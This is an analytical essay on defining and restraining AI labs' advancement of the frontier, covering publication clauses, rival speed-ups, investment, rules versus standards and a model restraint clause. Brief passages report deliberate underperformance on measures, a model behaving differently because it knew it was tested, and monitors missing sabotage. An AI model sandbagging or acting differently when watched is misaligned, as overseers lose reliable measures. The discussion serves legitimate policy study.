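Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently has real effects that must be weighed against each other. His answer is sound, but it also limits his own defence, because if rivals would soon have found a method anyway, publishing it early did less good as well as less harm.

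Research that seems far from products can serve both safety and capabilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network do, and Anthropic classed it as a way of checking whether models are safe. In 2023 a Stanford group used ideas from the field to design Hyena, an architecture meant to handle long texts with much less computation.

### The loss disclosures of late 2026

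OpenAI knew that publishing its pretraining losses would help competitors. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in full, Pachocki wrote that the figures give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, noting that labs rarely share such data. 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

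Each company gave the other information useful for planning, though neither published a training recipe. OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a much stronger model in reserve. Anthropic's disclosure that some frontier models had used less than 10^26 FLOP may be more useful to smaller developers, who now know they can get further with the chips they have.

The disclosures also helped people who want to slow AI down. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used OpenAI's figures to identify the recent acceleration in the company's pretraining, which outsiders could not have measured before. A strict ban on revealing progress would have kept those figures from them. It would also make most of the other tests in a restraint condition harder to apply, because those tests depend on knowing what labs have built.

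### What a publication clause would have to say

A workable clause might read:

> The lab will not disclose a result to other frontier developers, directly or by publishing it, for one year after obtaining it if an outside judge expects the disclosure to save any of them more than a month. Failed experiments count as results. The restriction ends early if another developer publishes the same result. It does not cover reports to regulators or auditors, or overall measurements of progress.

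The content rule also covers safety research, because rivals can use a method even if its inventor calls it safety research. The limit is one year because methods become outdated quickly, though a judge could extend it for an unusually powerful method. Choosing the audience is harder, because frontier developers have the most use for new safety methods but are also the companies the clause is meant to avoid accelerating. The judge could let the lab share an important safety method with them despite the expected speed-up, provided that the reason is published.

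The judge would also have to estimate when rivals would find the result on their own. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* describes multiple discovery, in which two groups independently reach the same idea, probably partly because both build on the same earlier work. Suppose Birch needs three months to put a published method to use. If it would have found the method on its own in ten months, publishing now saves it seven months. If it would have found the method in four, publishing saves it only one month, and the clause allows publication. A lab that wants to publish therefore has a reason to argue that its rivals are close.

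The table gives a rough idea of how a judge might have applied the clause to the historical cases at the time.

| Disclosure | Probable ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, 2017 | Allowed | Nobody could have shown that it would save a rival a month |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Uncertain | Rivals lacked the insight, but its value was not yet obvious |
| Corrected scaling laws, 2022 | Forbidden | Rivals could use them in their next training run |
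| o1's results, 2024 | Uncertain | They showed that the approach worked but gave no recipe |
| R1's recipe, 2025 | Allowed within days | Moonshot published a similar method |
| Loss curves, 2026 | Allowed | They were overall measurements of progress |

The clause would have missed RLHF, probably the most commercially important safety technique on the list, because its main effects came five years later. A judge can do little about that without blocking a lot of harmless basic research.

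Even a lab that published nothing would leak knowledge when its staff left. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and one outside commenter guessed that the new company had matched GPT-3 internally within about six months. Confidentiality agreements can stop people from taking documents, but a researcher who remembers which experiments failed is unlikely to repeat them for a new employer. California, where both companies are based, bars most noncompete agreements.

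Obeying the clause would be little evidence of a lab's restraint, since the lab already has a commercial reason to hide its best methods. A lab might also disguise a leak as marketing. A product announcement can mention "large-scale reinforcement learning" and include a chart of rising scores, and competent rivals will understand the hint. The judge could review announcements and remove such details, but customers would still see what the model can do. Keeping rivals from learning even that much would require restricting the release itself.

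## Defining advancement by its effect on competitors' pace

A judge who enforces a publication clause has to estimate how much time a disclosure would save a rival. The same estimate makes sense for anything else a lab does, such as launching a product, raising money or letting news of a project leak. On this definition, an action advances the frontier by:

A = T0 − T1

T0 is the date rivals would have reached a given capability without the action, and T1 is the date they reach it with the action. The action sped rivals up if A is positive and slowed them down if A is negative.

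A lab can set a record and hardly affect its rivals. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2's record score with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released eight days later, on 17 November 2026. Nobody can train such a model in eight days, so OpenAI would have had it anyway. Anthropic's launch may have persuaded OpenAI to release it a little sooner, but A for *building* a model at that level was about zero.

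A lab can also affect its rivals a great deal without setting a record. According to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, OpenAI officials had at one point considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Reuters also reported that in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4's launch on 14 March, the rumours brought its chatbot forward by 104 days (A = 104 days), even though Anthropic had not released anything.

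Reuters relied on four unnamed people, and OpenAI might have dropped the March plan for other reasons. Still, its report is much better evidence than the forum commenter's guess in 2023 that news of Claude had led to ChatGPT. The report also complicates praise Anthropic received in October 2023, when Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, and her co-authors commended it for holding a product back and so staying out of the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. If Reuters is right, rumours about the delayed product helped start the rush.

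The launch of a second-place model can also have a large A. Suppose Alder launches a model in June that scores 2 points below Birch's, and Birch, afraid of losing its lead, moves its next release from December to September. Alder's launch has an A of three months, even though its model does not advance the frontier under any test that compares its score with Birch's.

A can differ between capability levels. Suppose rivals were improving by 1 point a month and an action raises that to 1.5 points. They then reach a level 3 points higher in two months instead of three, so A is one month, and a level 12 points higher in eight months instead of twelve, so A is four months. An action that moves the frontier without changing its speed would have the same A at every level.

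The formula requires a capability level, a set of rivals, and a choice of whether rivals reach that level when they train a model or when they release it. It also requires a specific alternative to the launch, because launching a month later and never launching give different values of T0. The formula doesn't count the lab's own models, so a lab that secretly trained a model far more capable than everyone else's and disclosed nothing would have an A of zero.

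### How one lab changes another's pace

Most of the ways in which one lab affects another can work in both directions.

| Mechanism | How it can speed rivals up | How it can slow them down | Likely sign of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ideas | They adopt an approach they have seen work | They copy an approach that wastes their time | Positive |
| Pressure to release | They launch sooner and test less | A rushed launch takes staff away from the next model | Positive for releases, unclear for training |
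| Investment | Excitement brings money into the whole field | Investors back the lab instead of its rivals | Unclear |
| Talent | People who leave the lab take knowledge with them | The lab hires or keeps researchers whom rivals want | Often negative at first |
| Customers | Lost sales make rivals concentrate on winning them back | Lost revenue leaves less money for research | Unclear |
| Governments | Officials fund or favour rivals so that they can catch up | New rules delay everyone's launches | Unclear |

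OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, gave its rivals an idea to copy. Reuters reported, citing three people, that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei redirected researchers towards reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success. Anthropic released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025 (T1), about five and a half months after OpenAI announced o1. It is fairly clear that o1 sped Anthropic up, but nobody outside Anthropic knows by how much, because they don't know when it would have built such a model without o1's example.

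Keeping its talent is probably the clearest way a lab could slow its competitors. According to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, rivals offered Anthropic employees $100 million to $500 million in the summer of 2025, and most refused. Amodei said the company had lost two people to Meta. A lab that keeps its researchers denies rivals their help, though the rivals may hire other people with the money.

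Governments can react in ways no lab intended. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, other labs had reason to fear the same treatment and perhaps to delay their own launches. Some labs also try to shape the reaction. In late July, Altman showed officials and members of Congress a new model while the government was debating further regulation, according to 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. A government that thinks a foreign company is ahead may instead remove obstacles for its own labs.

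### Does a second strong lab split the money?

The post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release of Claude 3 by arguing that it would slow AI development by reducing investment. If OpenAI alone has the best version of a world-changing technology, it can charge high prices, and investors will pay a lot for a share of the profits. If several labs have comparable products, investors don't know which will win, so they divide their money. They also expect lower profits from all of them because the labs will compete on price. The post compared investors giving X billion dollars to OpenAI with investors giving X/3 billion each to OpenAI and Anthropic, a smaller total.

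The example assumes that a strong competitor reduces total investment by a third, from X to 2X/3. Critics can reply that competition increases the total, because each lab has to spend more to keep up and investors who missed the first company can buy into the second. Let g be total investment with two strong labs divided by the total with one. If the labs share the money equally, each gets gX/2.

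| g | OpenAI receives | Both labs together receive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.33X | 0.67X | OpenAI has less, and so does the field |
| 1.5 | 0.75X | 1.5X | OpenAI has less, but the field has more |
| 3 | 1.5X | 3X | OpenAI has more, and so does the field |

Anthropic's presence slows OpenAI only when g is below 2. It slows the whole field only when g is below 1, or below a slightly higher threshold if the two labs waste money repeating each other's work.

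Some of what the post predicted has happened. 凤凰网科技 reported that by August 2026 some of OpenAI's investors were hedging by investing in Anthropic, and that major investors had privately worried that OpenAI was burning cash too fast for its growth. Prices have also fallen. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September 2026, and that Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said their price war was reducing their ability to profit.

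But total investment has grown enormously. In January 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, a deal that featured in Fortune (2023)'s account of the chatbot race. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Huxiu's *你放假，AI在进化* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that on 1 October the Japanese investor SoftBank brought its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The expectation of a price war evidently did not deter these investors.

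Spending on hardware shows a similar pattern. The June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* put the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure at four times its level when GPT-4 came out. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the year Claude 3 came out.

These figures don't show what investors would have given a dominant OpenAI, but they can be used to work out what the post's ratio would require. SoftBank's total and Anthropic's May round add up to about $130 billion. If a second strong lab cuts investment by a third, a dominant OpenAI would have attracted about $195 billion instead. That is possible but hard to believe, because some of the money came from people looking for an alternative to OpenAI. Competition also gives each company a reason to raise more. DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026)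 describes both chief executives as hoping to use the proceeds of a stock-market listing to outpace each other. The post was probably right that investors would divide their money and that prices would fall, but probably wrong that the field would end up with less.

The post also dismissed the objection that more leading labs make an agreement to stop less likely, because no such agreement was expected. That premise is out of date, since Amodei and Altman both called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Every additional lab at the frontier is another competitor that has to agree, a drawback that was easy to ignore in 2024.

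### What rivals did

Google's was the best-known reaction to ChatGPT. The *New York Times* reported a "code red" inside the company, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to speed up AI development, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that every major Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a test launch of its chatbot, Bard.

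These reports describe decisions that Google made because of ChatGPT, so A was almost certainly positive for some of its products. The effect on Bard is less clear. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google had already been developing a chatbot and that OpenAI "put it out first" (Panchbhai, *Sundar Pichai Confirms Google Was Developing ChatGPT-Style AI*). If Google would otherwise have launched Bard in May 2023, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by about three months. Bard also used LaMDA, a language model that Google had built before ChatGPT came out, so A for that level of ability was zero. ChatGPT changed when the public got Google's chatbot and what Google's teams worked on next.

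Three years later, OpenAI declared a "Code Red" of its own in reaction to Google. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported it on 2 December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 nine days later. Nine days is long enough to move a launch but far too short to create a model, so GPT-5.2 as a whole can't have been a reaction to Google.

The evidence on DeepSeek's R1 is more contradictory. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and caused a fall in the stock market a week later. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, giving free users a reasoning model for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025). *Wired*, quoted in investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today* (2025), reported that OpenAI had brought the launch forward. But *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained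 it had kept to its original schedule.

BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* gives the sequence of Altman's announcements. He had announced o3-mini before R1's release, so OpenAI didn't develop the model in response to that release. He promised free access on 23 January, before the market fell but three days after R1 came out, so that promise could have been a response to R1. On 26 January he said that subscribers to the $20 plan would get 100 queries a day, but at launch, five days later, they got 150. Nobody has documented why OpenAI raised the number, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek was the reason.

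Soon after R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though he added that this wasn't its highest priority and that not everyone there agreed (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that August. Since the release followed Altman's statement, it is plausible that R1 influenced it. But gpt-oss-120b scored more than 9 points below GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Even if R1 led OpenAI to release gpt-oss-120b a year earlier than it otherwise would have, that didn't advance the frontier.

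By 2026 OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. In March its executives told staff they would narrow the company's focus to coding and business customers, and called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", according to Quartz. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* attributes the decision directly to the success of Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Reuters dates the turning point to an update of Claude Code in late 2025. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was about 4 points behind Google's on Epoch's index, so this is a case of a lab in second place changing a rival's plans.

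The size of A, and even its sign, depends on the capability. OpenAI's projects had included a video generator and consumer devices. Moving people from such work to coding should bring better coding agents sooner but delay better video models. Since coding agents also help with AI research, the move probably sped OpenAI up overall.

The launches of November 2026 are much weaker evidence of a reaction. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-6.2 Astra in response to Fable 5.2, but it could have set the price in response, because a company can change a price in an afternoon. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 80% of their predecessors' prices. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 also had matching prices. The two companies may be watching each other's prices, or they may face similar costs and customers. Without a record of OpenAI's decision, the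 matching prices only suggest that it was reacting to Fable 5.2.

### Why the estimate is hard

T1 is usually on the public record, at least for releases, but T0 is harder to establish because it is the date of something that never happened. OpenAI considered a March launch in 2022, and people who knew of the plan could describe it to reporters years later. Most plans are vaguer, and companies revise them constantly.

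The gaps between labs are also short compared with the errors. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, which gave rivals time to study it and change course. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex, and Epoch scores them only 0.3 points apart. In October, Mantell and Stewart placed Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the two joint leaders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If rivals will match a model within weeks anyway, an effect of ten days is hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay in testing.

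Several events that could change competitors' pace often happen at about the same time. In the week of R1's release, the Trump administration announced Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure project, and OpenAI launched an agent called Operator. Someone comparing AI investment before and after that week could credit R1 with spending that investors had been planning for months. Google in early 2023 was likewise responding both to ChatGPT and to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which was itself partly a bet on ChatGPT.

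The companies are poor judges of their own influence. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration", but if Reuters's sources are right, rumours of Claude determined when it began, which he may not have known. A lab bound by a rule against speeding up its rivals would also have a strong reason to believe that they would have done the same thing anyway. Anthropic's case for staying near the front assumes that it has considerable influence over other labs' safety practices, so it would be odd if it had no influence over their pace.

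Rivals aren't neutral either. A chief executive who wants to look calm will insist that their own launch was on schedule, and one who wants to motivate staff may exaggerate the threat. Executives' statements are most useful when they go against these interests. Altman's remark about open source is better evidence than OpenAI's denial that it rushed o3-mini, because he was admitting a mistake.

### Records and natural experiments

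The most useful records would be ones that labs made before they knew what their rivals would do. Each lab could give an outside auditor its planned launch dates, research priorities and computing budget once a month. After a rival's launch, the auditor would look for changes and read the messages that explained them. Labs usually run late, so the auditor should compare delays:

A ≈ D0 − D1

D0 is a lab's usual delay between its planned and actual dates, and D1 is its delay after the rival's action. If Birch is normally 30 days late but only 10 days late after Alder's launch, the estimated speed-up is 20 days, even though Birch still missed its target. A single case could easily be luck, so the auditor would need to average over many launches. The method also misses anything that affected the plan before Birch filed it, including rumours.

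A natural experiment would help with that problem. The best kind is an event that changes one lab's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its rivals. OpenAI provided a fairly good one in autumn 2026. Huxiu reports that shortly before its developer conference on 29 September, the company postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards for staying within its authorisation and for telling users clearly what it had done.

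If pressure from OpenAI makes other labs hurry, their planned launches should have moved later after that announcement. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but it is hard to tell whether that was a delay without knowing Anthropic's September schedule. The test is imperfect because OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at the same conference, so Anthropic and Google still had a new product to compete with. It had nearly the same performance on coding and computer use at a fifth of the price. Amodei and Altman had also called for a slowdown that month, which could have changed schedules by itself.

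The Commerce Department's order in June is another candidate, since Anthropic did not choose when to lose its foreign users. Rivals faced less competition abroad, which might have let them relax, but they also learned that the government could restrict them. If their launches slipped, an auditor would have to read their internal messages to learn which of these had delayed them. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run until January is less useful, because the safety concerns behind it may also be slowing other labs.

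Labs could try to manipulate the records. If Birch filed a launch date three months later than the one it really expected, its on-time release would look like a rushed response to Alder. The auditor could check the filed date against evidence that is more expensive to fake, such as when Birch had reserved chips for serving the new model and booked outside testers.

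## Turning the measures into a condition that can be applied

An auditor can estimate how much Alder's launch sped Birch up by comparing Birch's planned and actual launch dates, but only months later, when it is too late for Alder to use the estimate in deciding whether to launch. By contrast, Alder can check its plans against a compute limit before it trains anything. Whoever drafts a restraint condition has to decide how much of it to settle in advance, a choice legal scholars have studied for decades.

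### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard, because a driver learns exactly what it means only when a court decides the case.

A lab can tell for itself whether a plan complies with the rule "No training run above 10^26 FLOP". But the rule wrongly prohibits a wasteful run that produces a mediocre model, and may wrongly allow an efficient run that produces the best model in the world. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both use the same 10^26 figure.

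The assurance Moskovitz remembered, "not meaningfully advance the frontier", is a standard, so it could cover efficient training runs, specialised models and whatever else labs come up with. Kaplow's analysis gives such wording some support. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is worth writing mainly when the same question comes up often, and frontier launches are relatively rare.

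But someone has to decide how a standard applies to particular cases. If a judge had ruled in March 2024 that Claude 3 Opus was not a meaningful advance, Anthropic would have had some idea of how far its next model could go. Nobody was responsible for making such rulings, so the argument started again with the next launch. If Anthropic had a private definition, as a commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* suggested, the phrase was a rule for the company but a standard for everyone else, which favored the company.

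Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how detailed a rule is as a separate choice from when its content is set. A rule can therefore fix a formula in advance, rather than one crude number, and leave a judge to enter the scores when applying it. The lab can then predict the verdict fairly well, and the test still follows the state of the field.

### What a limit does to its own measure

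Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target people have to meet. Researchers can trust pretraining loss now, for example, because a lab that distorts its own figures only misleads itself. If labs had to keep their loss above a limit, each would benefit from reporting a worse figure.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples of ways to get a worse loss include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and letting the format of the test text drift away from what the model is used to. The model may be just as strong after reinforcement learning. Even without cheating, a lab choosing between two equally good training recipes has a reason to pick the one with the worse loss, and after a few such choices the old relationship between loss and ability no longer holds.

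Customers don't pay for low loss, so the distortion costs the lab almost nothing. Kaplan argues that a composite index is harder to push down because the lab must either make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch the lie. The AI Futures Project suggests two ways to detect deliberate underperformance. Auditors can briefly train the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and automated auditors can search the lab's research for training that made the model perform badly. Benchmark designers usually worry about inflated scores, but a restraint condition should rely mainly on measures that are hard to lower artificially.

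### Rivals, fixed levels and people as baselines

Suppose Alder has a model that scores 180 in January, when Birch's best model scores 174. By July, Birch sells one that scores 181. A promise not to exceed the best rival model forbids Alder's release in January and allows it in July. A fixed limit of 178 forbids it in both months. If the baseline is human ability, whether Alder can release the model in July depends on which people count and whether people have become more capable since January.

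A specified capability level, as in the AI Futures Project's reading of "pacing the frontier", is the natural choice for someone who worries more about what a model can do than about who builds it first. The level is hard to choose and to defend. When the project applies the idea to models that automate AI research, it expects the limit to rise over time, so companies would have a reason to lobby before each revision.

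The project regards capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. It would prefer to limit the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company, perhaps to 1% a month. In its example, this lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, which is still appalling. A company with unusually good safeguards could build a stronger model than a fixed capability limit would allow. But assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, so the condition would work more like a standard than a rule. The project concedes that this makes the condition more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

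In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, writes that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

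The proposal suggests perplexity as a yardstick, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". An IQ score compares a person with other people, but perplexity has no obvious human baseline, because nobody can write down a probability for each of 100,000 possible tokens at every position in a file of code. Time horizons would fit the proposal better because METR already measures them in human working time.

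The clause about growing human abilities also needs to define "people". If the term includes people with AI assistants, a lab that sells a better assistant raises the limit on its own next model. The comparison group should probably work without AI, even though fewer and fewer experts work that way.

Some supporters of a limit on intelligence have been just as vague. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers at a Berkeley conference that autumn favoured one but offered few details. Newton thought enforcing such a limit would take powers that no single lab or country has. A promise to stay behind one's rivals is much less ambitious, but a single lab can keep it without others' help.

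### Combining several measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside measures of general capability, evasion of monitoring and AI's effect on the speed of AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If that is right, a very low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, and can justify stopping a lab to run more tests. But a high loss is no evidence that a model is weak, so loss alone should never be enough to clear one.

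Turning a list of measures into a test requires a rule for combining them. Suppose there are two hypothetical limits, a loss of 0.89 and a score of 145 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 crossed only the first, and o3 crossed only the second. If crossing *either* limit counts as an advance, both models advanced the frontier, even though GPT-4.5 scored below the older o1. If a model must cross *both*, neither did, even though o3 was the strongest of the three.

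The same thing happens with more measures. Suppose a judge uses four measures whose errors are independent. Each one wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and misses a real advance 30% of the time.

| A model advances the frontier if | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Real advances missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure triggers | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| At least two trigger | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| All four trigger | Almost none | 76% |

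Requiring two is a weaker compromise than it looks because real measures share errors. If all four made exactly the same mistakes, using four would be no better than using one. Labs would also respond to the rule. Under the "all" version, a lab could avoid meeting the condition by gaming a single measure, and loss would be easy to game. Under the "any" version, it would have to keep every score down, but a rival or critic would need only one bad result to accuse it.

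Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar choice in defining which research a compute cap should cover. They preferred false positives to false negatives, and they wanted a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabeling their work. That preference makes sense when a false alarm wastes some effort and a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. It also supports using "any" for a short list of measures, each with a decent margin, but with a list of thirty, the same rule would flag nearly everything.

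### One release under every definition

Alder launches a model on 1 June. It scores 171 on a composite index, one point above Birch's best model, which has been on sale for three weeks. Birch's previous best scored 167. Alder trained its model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 30% of the compute used in the largest known run, which was Birch's. Alder's model leads in coding by 6 points and costs half as much per task as Birch's. Alder's staff had used it for eight weeks before the launch. Its base model has a loss of 0.72, and Alder's announcement gives scores but no training methods.

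| Definition of an advance | Has Alder advanced the frontier? | Alder's best defence | Fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index lead of more than 2 points at launch | No | The lead is 1 point | At a higher reasoning setting, the lead is 4 points |
| Any lead over rivals' released models | Yes | A second run could reverse a 1-point lead | Alder stays ahead in repeated runs |
| More compute than the largest known run | No | It used 30% as much | A far larger unreleased model wrote most of the training data |
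| More than twice Birch's effective compute | No | Its methods are 4 times as efficient, so the ratio is 1.2 | At full scale they are 8 times as efficient, so the ratio is 2.4 |
| Pretraining loss below 0.70 | No | The loss is 0.72 | After a little more ordinary training, it drops to 0.69 |
| Index lead of more than 2 points at first internal use | Yes, by 171 to 167 | Staff used it only for safety tests | Logs show it writing training code for the next model |
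| First place in any category | Yes, in coding | The lead comes from Alder's own coding software | It also leads on secret problems with neutral software |
| Better score at a given price | Yes | A lower price adds no new ability | On a fixed budget, it completes cyberattacks that no other model can |
| Publishing something that saves rivals over a month | No | The announcement contains no method | Birch's records show that a chart in it ended a long search |
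| Speeding rivals up | Not yet known | Birch kept to its plans | Birch moved its next launch forward the following day |
| Exceeding a specified index level of 175 | No | It is 4 points below | With better tools, it scores 176 |
| Exceeding people by too much | No verdict, because nobody has set a limit | People can still monitor it | Monitors miss sabotage that testers had told it to attempt |
| "Meaningfully" advancing the frontier | Probably not | One point is under four weeks of progress | Alder told investors that no rival could catch up that year |

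The index test uses the same score, rival and margin at first internal use and at launch, but the results are opposite because Birch released a better model between the two dates.

Alder holds much of the evidence in the last column. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark and try better tools, but they can't read Alder's logs, find out which model wrote its training data or measure its efficiency at full scale. If critics have to prove that Alder advanced the frontier, Alder will win many cases by withholding evidence. This is the main reason for putting the burden of proof on the lab.

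### A model clause

The clause below uses several measures and treats a large lead on any of them as an advance. It leaves out training compute, price and publication, which would each need a separate promise.

> 1. **Measure.** The judge scores the model on a named edition of a composite index, and on secret tests of cyberattack and AI research. The best score anyone obtains counts.
> 2. **Events.** The lab needs the judge's approval before it (a) uses the model for research on stronger models, (b) gives access to anyone outside the lab except the judge, or (c) releases it generally. A major change to the model's tools or settings makes it a new model.
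> 3. **Baseline and date.** For event (a), the baseline is the best score of any model the lab finished training at least 60 days earlier. For events (b) and (c), it is the best score of any other developer's model that has been on general sale for at least 14 days. The judge freezes all scores on the day the lab applies.
> 4. **Margin.** The judge refuses approval if the model's lead over the baseline is more than 3 points on the index or 5 percentage points on either secret test. The lab's releases may not raise the highest public index score by more than 5 points in any 12 months.
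> 5. **Judge.** An outside evaluator with employee-like access decides within 14 days and publishes the verdict with reasons. The lab cannot dismiss the evaluator.
> 6. **Burden of proof.** The lab must show that each lead is at least 80% likely to be within the margin. The judge treats a missing score as a lead.

The 60-day part of the condition is a waiting period. If a new model is much better than the lab's older ones, the lab may not use it for research until it is 60 days old, when it becomes part of the baseline. The lab may use a slightly better model right away.

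Because scores are uncertain, the lead a lab is allowed depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Epoch AI's bounds for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, run from 151.5 to 158.4. Suppose the difference between two models has a standard error of 2 points. If the lab must be 80% sure that its true lead is under 3 points, its measured lead can be no more than about 1.3. If critics must be 80% sure that the true lead is over 3, the lab can have a measured lead of up to about 4.7. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 3.7 points at launch would have failed the first version and passed the second.

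The clause borrows its idea of the judge from *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Here the claim would be "this model is within the margin". Apollo warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. Apollo might do such work itself, so it has an interest in the idea, but the warning is fair. The clause at least deals with the last problem, because the lab cannot go ahead without approval.

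Event (a) is the hardest to check, because the judge has to know what staff used a model for. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every computing job and regularly publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they classified as something other than capabilities research. They also want companies to make disclosures in documents where false statements carry a penalty, starting with the frameworks that SB 53 requires and moving to financial reports. Without such a penalty, a lab could sign the clause and ignore it.

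Alder's release passes the index part of the clause because its lead is 1 point, and its coding record and price don't matter. Alder's internal use of the model may not pass. If its best older model scored 166 and staff used the new one for capabilities research as soon as training ended, Alder broke the clause eight weeks before anyone outside the company knew about the model. Staff should have waited until four days after the launch to use it for that research.

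The clause would have had a large effect on Anthropic in 2026. According to 机器之心, the internal models Anthropic disclosed from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the company's own index. Each step is more than 3 points, so the September and November models would probably have had to wait. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead on Epoch's index at launch would also have been too large. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, would have counted towards the baseline from 1 December, but whether Fable 5.2 then met the condition would still have depended on the index. Epoch scored the two models about level, but Fable 5.2 led by 3 points on Anthropic's index, which is too much if the lab must be 80% sure that its true lead is within the margin.

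### What its authors might regret

Holding back Fable 5.2 might have kept a better-behaved model from customers. Anthropic scored four recent models for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger base models learn good behaviour more readily. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have scored better partly because it behaved differently during the test. Stronger base models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Still, anyone who signs the clause should expect it to block a safer model at some point, because its measures don't take safety into account.

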